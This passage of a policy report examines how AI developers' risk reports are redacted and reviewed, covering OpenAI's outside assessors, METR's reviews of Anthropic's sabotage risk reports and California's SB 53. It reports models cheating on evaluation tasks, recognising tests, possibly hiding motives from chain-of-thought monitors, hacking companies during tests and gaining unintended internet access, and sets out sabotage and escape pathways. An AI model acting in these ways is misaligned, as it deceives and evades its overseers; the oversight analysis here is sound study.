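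Transluce has editorial control of its report, although OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because a model like M could sabotage research long before any customer used it. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, including those about internal-only models.

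Apollo's terms resemble Greenblatt's proposal in one respect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly was an essential part of the agreement.

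The rules on conversations with employees are stricter. If an engineer told Apollo that M had recognised some tests, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might not know that it concerned the tests.

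These terms fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders have missed. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

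OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

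## Anthropic's redacted risk reports and METR's reviews of them

About a year before OpenAI named its four assessors, Anthropic let METR read its full argument about the risk from one of its models and published a redacted version. METR then published a review that included its opinion of the redactions. Anthropic has repeated the arrangement at least twice, so readers can compare what a confidential reviewer found with what the public could have found.

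### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on 28 October 2025. It dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when work on the report began. Anthropic's policy at the time required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model passed a certain capability level, which none had yet done. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise as practice for meeting that requirement. They called it a risk report because they were describing the existing risk, and did not claim to have reached a level of safety set in advance.

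The report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It relied on three general claims:

1. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone told it to.
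3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic then examined nine pathways by which sabotage might lead to catastrophe. Several involved the company's own research. For example, the model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide flaws in code to help a later model, or corrupt the data used to train one. In others, it might escape and run on its own, sabotage research at another AI developer, or distort decisions inside a major government. For each pathway, Anthropic listed the factors that reduced the risk and estimated how strong they were.

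Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from the public version that would have directly increased the risk of misuse, or that would have revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It marked each redaction where it occurred. The redacted passages covered how the company filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research.

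### What METR received

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both versions of the report and an unredacted draft of a critical review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Anthropic also provided sample data from its alignment tests and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed an important threshold for autonomy.

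METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions underlying METR's assessment. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. Such a checklist addresses the problem of omitted evidence, as when Boeing never gave the FAA its ten-second simulator test for the 737 MAX. A company that leaves a bad result out of a report can claim that it had no duty to include it, but it would have to lie to confirm that nothing was missing.

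METR cannot publish Anthropic's answers. It tried to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published its review, it had managed to interview only one employee. One interview is a weak check on ten assumptions, though METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the company's answers.

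One of METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs of bad intentions, but if training rewards or penalises what the model writes there, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it is about to do. Anthropic had said in the checklist that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

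A reader of the public draft could not have found this mistake. Anthropic did not know about it until METR asked, so a reader of the unredacted draft probably could not have found it either.

### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions in four ways:

| Test | Question | METR's answer for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material is missing, and how much? | Relatively small technical passages, all marked |
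| Justification | Does the reviewer agree with the published reasons? | Yes |
| Balance | Is the balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency reasonable? | Yes |
| Materiality | Do any redactions matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | METR identified one group of redactions that mattered to its assessment |

The important redactions concerned the differences between models. Anthropic removed its estimate of how much more "effective compute" it used for Opus 4 than for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with how well the company uses it, so tripling the computing power and making each unit three times as productive raises effective compute ninefold. A modest increase would make it less likely that Opus 4 had much greater abilities than Sonnet 3.7, which would support Anthropic's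 first claim. Anthropic also removed details of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1, which METR needed to judge whether the report's conclusions applied to both.

The estimate passed the first three tests. Anthropic had marked the redaction, its commercial reason was genuine, and METR thought competitors could plausibly benefit from the figure. But the estimate was material because METR relied on it. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. Anthropic then said in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR considered it appropriate to withhold the estimate and the details themselves from the public text.

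METR thought that publishing any of the redacted passages would have brought marginal benefits at best. The redacted figure was material, but it was probably more useful to a reviewer who could ask how Anthropic had calculated it. Even METR could not verify it directly and had to trust the company's figures, although Anthropic explained some of its method and showed whether the model's score on a programming test fitted the expected trend.

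The wording of the materiality test also leaves a gap, because it covers only redactions that matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report. Suppose a reviewer agrees with a claim only because of a redacted figure. Read literally, the test would not count that redaction as material, although it is the one a public reader would most need to know about. METR avoided the problem by saying which redactions mattered to its assessment as a whole.

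### What a public reader could check

The public could read the three claims, follow most of the reasoning about the nine pathways, and see the results of many tests. Outsiders could also use Opus 4, a large advantage that the engineers who wanted to assess Boeing's repairs lacked. METR had separately measured how long a task Opus 4 could complete and published its method.

Public readers could not check the compute estimate, the ten checklist answers or the employee's account. They had to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic about some of these. METR did confirm that Anthropic had marked every redaction, so readers knew that the company had not silently changed the text elsewhere.

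METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three and nine. METR defined a significant issue as one that created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion. The drop in the total doesn't show how many problems Anthropic fixed, because some issues in the final list were new and Anthropic had also dealt with others that METR raised in conversation.

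Two of the three remaining significant issues concerned hidden misalignment. Anthropic had argued that a model with a strategy for hiding its motives would have to work it out in writing, where someone could notice. METR replied that a model might hide its motives almost instinctively, especially if training had discouraged it from writing such thoughts down. It might also recognise a test without writing anything about it, which would make good behaviour in the test less reassuring. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the sabotage required in two of the pathways.

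A careful outsider could have raised all three from the public text. METR's access mainly helped it judge how serious they were. For example, METR knew from Anthropic's private answers that there had been some training pressure on the chain of thought.

### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic later promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the first, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR again read the full version, asked more than two dozen questions, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

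Anthropic made five redactions in this report, labelling four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) suggests that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. One of the other four passages contained no intellectual property, although METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. None of the redacted information had much influence on METR's conclusions.

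METR's main disagreements with the report were about evidence that Anthropic had published. METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, so its good behaviour in them proved less than Anthropic suggested. METR had also found 19 cases of the model cheating on METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. Other researchers contributed evidence from their own experiments on the model. Part of METR's case against the report therefore depended on public access to the model, which redacting the report could not affect.

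The other major disagreement was about the limits of the model's capabilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey, reporting that none of the 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools. But Anthropic's system card for the same model showed that three of them had first said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. Anyone who read both documents could have found the discrepancy between them.

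Anthropic and METR settled other questions in private correspondence. METR had doubts about Anthropic's automated search for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic supplied further results and told METR that the search had failed for 4 per cent of the tasks, but staff had done a basic check on those. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed problems with a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. It thought the published score was probably too high. The disclosure made the model seem slightly less dangerous, but it made METR more suspicious of the report's other experiments.

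Neither fact was in the risk report that Anthropic first sent to METR, and the public learned of both through METR's review. METR did not assess whether the report should have included everything Anthropic shared privately. This leaves a gap, because a review of redactions covers passages that a company wrote and then removed, but not information that the company never included.

Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft. METR's second review, of a version dated 3 March, dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR advised people to read its first review, which gave its opinion of the report Anthropic originally sent. If METR had published only the second, readers would not have known how much the original needed fixing.

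METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion but says it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. The review could improve the report, but it came too late to inform the release decision.

### Evidence that did not support the conclusion

METR judged one section of Anthropic's broader February 2026 risk report most harshly. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Such automation could be dangerous if AI began improving AI much faster than people could respond.

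METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had again relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the broad answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer similar surveys accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

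Anthropic's summary also mistakenly counted one participant's missing answer as a "no". In a small survey, one answer can noticeably change the result. In a hypothetical survey of 16 people, if 15 answered no and one didn't answer, the same mistake would produce a unanimous "16 out of 16". A reader who sees only the total cannot catch the error.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate, but it would leave out that Anthropic's report had not made the case for its conclusion. An offshore regulator that found a safety case inadequate in this way could send it back.

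The faults METR found in the three reports were not equally visible to outsiders.

| Report | Fault | Could a reader of public documents find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Anthropic assumed that a model would have to write down a plan to hide its motives | Yes |
| Pilot, October 2025 | Anthropic at first underestimated training pressure on the chain of thought | No. It discovered this after METR asked, and corrected the report |
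| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | "0 of 16" left out five people's original answers | Yes, by comparing the report with the system card |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The search of training tasks failed for 4 per cent of them | No |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | A test of hidden tasks had problems with its method | No |
| Risk report, February 2026 | The staff survey was too weak to support the conclusion | Largely |
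| Risk report, February 2026 | A missing answer counted as a "no" | Not from the total alone |

Outsiders could find weak reasoning, but private access was more useful for finding wrong or missing facts. METR learned several of the private facts by asking questions rather than by reading the redacted passages, so a confidential reader who received only the unredacted document would have missed them too.

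### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

Anthropic has since written rules for both redaction and outside review into its frontier AI framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic may redact material for reasons that "include but are not limited to" complying with the law or a contract, protecting intellectual property, preventing harm to the public and protecting people's privacy, so it may also redact for reasons not listed. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason.

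A marked redaction can still tell readers very little. In the contents page of Anthropic's February risk report, one entry reads only "Appendix redacted", which shows that an appendix exists but not what it is about.

Outside review is required only if a report meets two conditions. One is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research.

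Second, the public version must be "significantly redacted", meaning that it omits information a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone reading only that version "could not meaningfully assess" whether they agree with Anthropic. The policy leaves this judgement to Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

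These rules are so narrow that they would not require an outside review for model M. If M's developer redacted the monitor's catch rate, the report would probably count as significantly redacted, but M only runs experiments for one team and could not replace the company's whole research staff. Whether a review is required depends on how much research a model can automate, even though a less capable model could still sabotage important work.

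When a review does take place, Anthropic will remove from the report only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It may divide the report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one. Reviewers cannot publish confidential details such as a model's size, cost or design, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. This is better for the public than the NRC's protective orders, which can keep a reader's findings secret.

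It is also an improvement on the Opus 4.6 review, when Anthropic could veto publication of METR's whole document. Anthropic didn't use the veto, but it did get METR to reword its description of one minor issue, which revealed too much about how the model had changed since Opus 4.5. METR disclosed the change and said the missing information was not important to its major conclusions.

### Who picks the reviewers and decides when they are needed

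The obvious objection is that Anthropic controls most of this process. It writes the report, chooses the redactions, decides whether a model is highly capable, picks the reviewers and can rewrite the policy. Version 3.4 of the policy revised the threshold for automated research, one of the two conditions for compulsory review. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, which had proved difficult to define. That explanation may well be right, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the revision was necessary or just suited Anthropic.

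To guard against abuse, the policy requires reviewers to have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic, and reasons to be candid. Anthropic should not choose a team that depends entirely on work from companies like itself. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, and the Trust can request a review even when the policy does not require one (Anthropic, 2026). But that review may be private, so the public might never see its findings.

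Employees are another check, since they can compare the full report with the public one and complain if too much is missing. Version 3.4 weakened this check somewhat by requiring Anthropic to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. The others receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was important to its risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

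METR's record suggests that a reviewer the company has chosen can still be critical. METR published its finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic did not stop it. But METR also accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, though those conclusions may have been right. The arrangement will face a harder test when a reviewer thinks a profitable model is too dangerous to use.

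Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review, and calls its approach an experiment. That is a fair reason to start with a voluntary system, but it does not explain why the company should decide when review becomes compulsory. Anthropic could give that decision to the Trust before a profession of reviewers develops.

Another weakness is that executives can currently make their decision before any outside reviewer has finished reading the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

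### The August 2026 report

Anthropic has continued to publish reports and correct them. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, appeared on 7 April. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that staff had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system. Readers could apparently have taken the original wording to describe a broader test.

On 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The new report also covered Model 2, a more capable model that the company did not plan to release. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so they lacked the kind of independent evidence about Model 2 that had been useful in assessing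 Opus 4.6.

The Trust had not requested an outside review. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 per cent of the past research problems in an internal test, but Anthropic thought a score of about 85 per cent would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Anthropic therefore did not consider Model 2 highly capable, and its policy did not require a review.

Working from the public version, the blogger thezvi (2026) noticed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that two of Anthropic's ratings were hard to reconcile. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported an overall risk rating of "very low", but it rated one component of that risk, misalignment deliberately trained into a model, as "low". A total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

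He also examined Anthropic's estimate of the risk from new biological weapons. Anthropic put the chance that a given group would try to develop one at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 0.2 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2), or one in 500, for each group. Anthropic's highest estimate was one in 50, so thezvi asked how many groups the company had in mind. Ten groups would account for both that figure and its lowest estimate, one in 20,000. He thought several of the probabilities were too low, and readers could replace them with their own.

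thezvi had expected stronger arguments, and became slightly less confident that the risk was low after reading the report. But he praised Anthropic for disclosing embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet. His favourable opinion depended on the redactions not hiding anything much worse. Anthropic had asked Claude, its own AI model, to review the report, and Claude's published comments suggested that the company had redacted at least one item in full. An outside reviewer could have told the public whether that item was material.

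*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes risk reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what companies say about themselves.

### Later disclosures and earlier claims

Some of the August disclosures cast doubt on Anthropic's earlier statements. The company had found more cases in which training had exposed the chain of thought to the system that calculated rewards. It estimated that this affected 0.2 per cent of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1 per cent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic admitted that it had previously believed it had removed almost all such errors. METR had uncovered an early version of the problem in 2025 by asking one question, but neither METR's review nor Anthropic's later checks had revealed its full extent.

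Anthropic also reported running 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. If Anthropic did not know the filters were missing when it wrote the February report, publishing that report in full would not have revealed the problem. An investigator would have had to check whether the filters were running.

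In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests. According to thezvi, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's troubles. He thought this undermined Anthropic's confidence that it would notice a model misbehaving.

These incidents weaken a type of argument Anthropic had used since the pilot, that it had found no concerning incidents. In October 2025, METR had advised the company to put more effort into finding and recording incidents to make this argument more convincing. The incidents do not show that the pilot's conclusion was wrong, because they involved newer models than Opus 4.

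Members of Congress then asked for more information. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) described another case, from the UK AI Security Institute, in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a test. Anthropic said it would work with METR on an independent review. In a second letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic to publish a full account, including METR's findings, and called the company's refusal to provide some information "deeply concerning". A member of Congress can publicly ask for METR's findings because Anthropic has announced the review.

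### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI also publishes system cards for its models, and METR used a similar assurance checklist when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, which the congressional letter cited as an example for Anthropic to follow. But under OpenAI's guidelines for training, the safety cases themselves stay inside the company, except for what auditors and assessors see.

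Google DeepMind has published something closer to a true safety case, arguing that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. Barrett and colleagues later reviewed the argument. Its claim was narrower than Anthropic's because it covered only the model's abilities.

Both companies, along with Anthropic and Meta, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act without permission. METR wrote this report itself and stated that, except where noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. With a similar statement, readers of Anthropic's August report would have known whether the missing item mattered.

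## California's SB 53: published frameworks and confidential summaries

Anthropic publishes its risk reports under a policy that it wrote and can change. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has also required the largest AI developers to publish some information about catastrophic risk and to send the state more information confidentially. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025.

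### Who has to disclose what

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

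The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

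Developers disclose some documents to the public and others to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise catastrophic risks | By the time they release a new or substantially modified model | The public |
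| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | OES |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | OES, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |

A large developer must explain in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around the developer's oversight. It must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators in the transparency report. It can meet this requirement with a system card that contains the same information.

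A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes a model available to others. In the earlier example, the safety team could use M for six months before the public had a right to any document about it. OES should receive two summaries in that time, but the first might arrive three months after the team started using M. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 would not have needed a transparency report either, though Anthropic described it publicly.

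### No duty to argue that a model is safe

SB 53 does not require a developer to write or publish a safety argument. The framework describes a procedure, and the transparency report summarises the assessments that procedure called for. The law sets no minimum for what the assessments must cover or how low the risk must be. A developer could report a serious risk and still release the model if its own framework allowed this.

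The law comes closest to asking for an argument in one of the ten subjects, which requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the developer does not have to publish its reasoning for any particular decision. When M's developer eventually released M, it could probably satisfy the law by reporting that M had passed 3,000 sabotage tests and that an outside evaluator had examined the monitor. Readers of that report would not learn about the 20 acts of sabotage that the tests could not rule out.

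SB 53 has a more modest aim than the rules for British oil platforms. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, and government bodies then verify what the companies say.

It is less clear how the state would verify compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

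### The redaction clause

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 only where this is "necessary" for one of the following:

- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
- to comply with federal or state law

SB 53 lets developers redact only for the reasons it lists, whereas Anthropic's own policy lets the company redact for reasons the policy does not list. The law's list does not include embarrassment. It does not include privacy either, although the exception for complying with other laws probably covers much of it.

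In the published version, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. If M's developer blacked out the monitor's catch rate, it might write "measured performance of a monitoring system, withheld to protect cybersecurity". A reader would then know what kind of fact was missing and could judge whether it mattered. "Appendix redacted", the entry on the contents page of Anthropic's February risk report, would not be enough on its own in a document that SB 53 requires.

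The law does not require anyone to check the redactions. The developer does not send the unredacted text to the state, and no agency has a standing right to ask for it. The attorney general could try to obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit, and the five-year retention rule means it should still exist, but he would need some reason to look. The NRC, by contrast, requires a sworn justification before it withholds a trade secret.

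In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), that bill would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a way to shut their models down, and would have clarified their liability for harm. It would also have let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol and the auditor's unredacted report on request. The auditor and the attorney general could therefore have compared the full documents with the public ones. SB 53 does not require an audit or give the attorney general this access.

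Wiener told a conference in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the new law and that audits could return under California's next governor, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports. Newsom has since signed two laws setting standards for AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

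Like METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions, the clause does not cover information that a company never included. The gap is wider under SB 53 because the law asks mostly for summaries. M's developer could simply leave out the catch rate, and it would then have no redaction to justify and no duty under this clause to retain the figure.

### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came from people who compared two public documents. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which serves as its frontier AI framework.

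*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, describes the dispute over what that level required. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. This mattered legally because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework.

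OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. But it also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the statement in the report was meant to clarify it.

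Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. He thought OpenAI should have followed the framework or updated it before the release. His objection has some force under SB 53, which requires a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework. If a company can narrow a commitment by explaining it in a system card, it can avoid admitting that it has changed the commitment. But if the wording was ambiguous, explaining it publicly was better than leaving readers to guess.

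The second part of the dispute was about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that proxy tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, showed that it did not, but had also said that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Outsiders could question the proxy tests, but they could not read the internal discussion behind the experts' judgement.

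Publication let a small group find a possible breach within days, but the group could not settle the matter because one half of OpenAI's defence rested on evidence inside the company. OpenAI did not need to redact that evidence, since it could leave it out of a summary. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. Companies must adopt a safety plan of their choice, follow it and tell the truth about it, and they can change it as needed. Holding companies to their own plans also gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. If the framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the Midas Project would have had no specific commitment to compare with the company's conduct.

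### The trade-secret objection

Two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, warned in Lawfare that the redaction clause could defeat the purpose of publishing frameworks. His article, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), also discussed similar bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois.

He argued that trade secrets at an AI company go well beyond its training methods and computing budgets. They can include failed methods, safety tests, and even the fact that the company is pursuing a particular ability. If a company invented a very efficient test that a competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea, the company could redact the whole test and still comply, leaving the public unable to judge whether the test was any good.

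A company might also claim trade secrecy for information that does not qualify. Often it is unclear whether something is a trade secret until a court decides, so the company has a strong incentive to redact first. Since SB 53 has no procedure for testing the claim, Hattingh thought the law would in effect presume that every redaction was valid.

Hattingh suggested two changes. The first would bar a company from withholding information as a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. Under the second, the company would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge the redactions after hearing the company's side. Both resemble the NRC's practice. He also cites federal rules on hazardous chemicals, under which members of the public can ask the government to challenge a claim of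 secrecy.

He wanted the first change made early because of the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to take private property without compensation. Courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had supplied under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data supplied without one. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and protected the tobacco company Philip Morris's ingredient list, even though nobody had explicitly promised to keep it secret. Hattingh feared that if AI companies got used to strong protection, a later, stricter disclosure law might be unconstitutional. The AI company xAI has already challenged a different California law, on training data, as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General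 Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports.

Hattingh read the bills as letting developers redact whatever they consider necessary, but the enacted text allows only redactions that "are necessary", so a court could find that a particular redaction was not. A large developer that publishes a non-compliant document can face a civil penalty, so the attorney general can contest redactions, though doing so is slow and expensive.

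Frameworks may also contain few trade secrets worth redacting, because they describe general procedures and AI companies were already publishing them voluntarily. The most valuable secrets are in the evidence about particular models, and SB 53 requires only a summary of that evidence. Hattingh's objection therefore matters less for SB 53 than it would for a future law that required companies to publish the evidence itself.

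His first remedy would not always work best either. It might have forced Anthropic to publish its estimate of the effective compute behind Claude Opus 4, although METR agreed with that redaction. When a secret is more useful to a specialist who can ask questions than to the public, requiring confidential review may be better. Hattingh's rule would not necessarily reveal M's catch rate, because the developer could instead withhold it to protect cybersecurity.

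### False statements and employees who know better

SB 53's ban on false statements limits what a company can gain by redacting. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

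Suppose M's monitor caught only 40 per cent of attempts instead of 90. The developer might be entitled to redact the figure. But if it also wrote that serious sabotage was very unlikely to escape the monitor, that statement could be misleading, since 12 of the 20 acts would get through. The ban discourages false reassurance, but the developer could still write only that it had a monitor.

Under the law, good faith can excuse a statement but not a failure to follow the framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a court could in principle decide that OpenAI misread its framework and broke its own rules, even if its reading was honest and reasonable.

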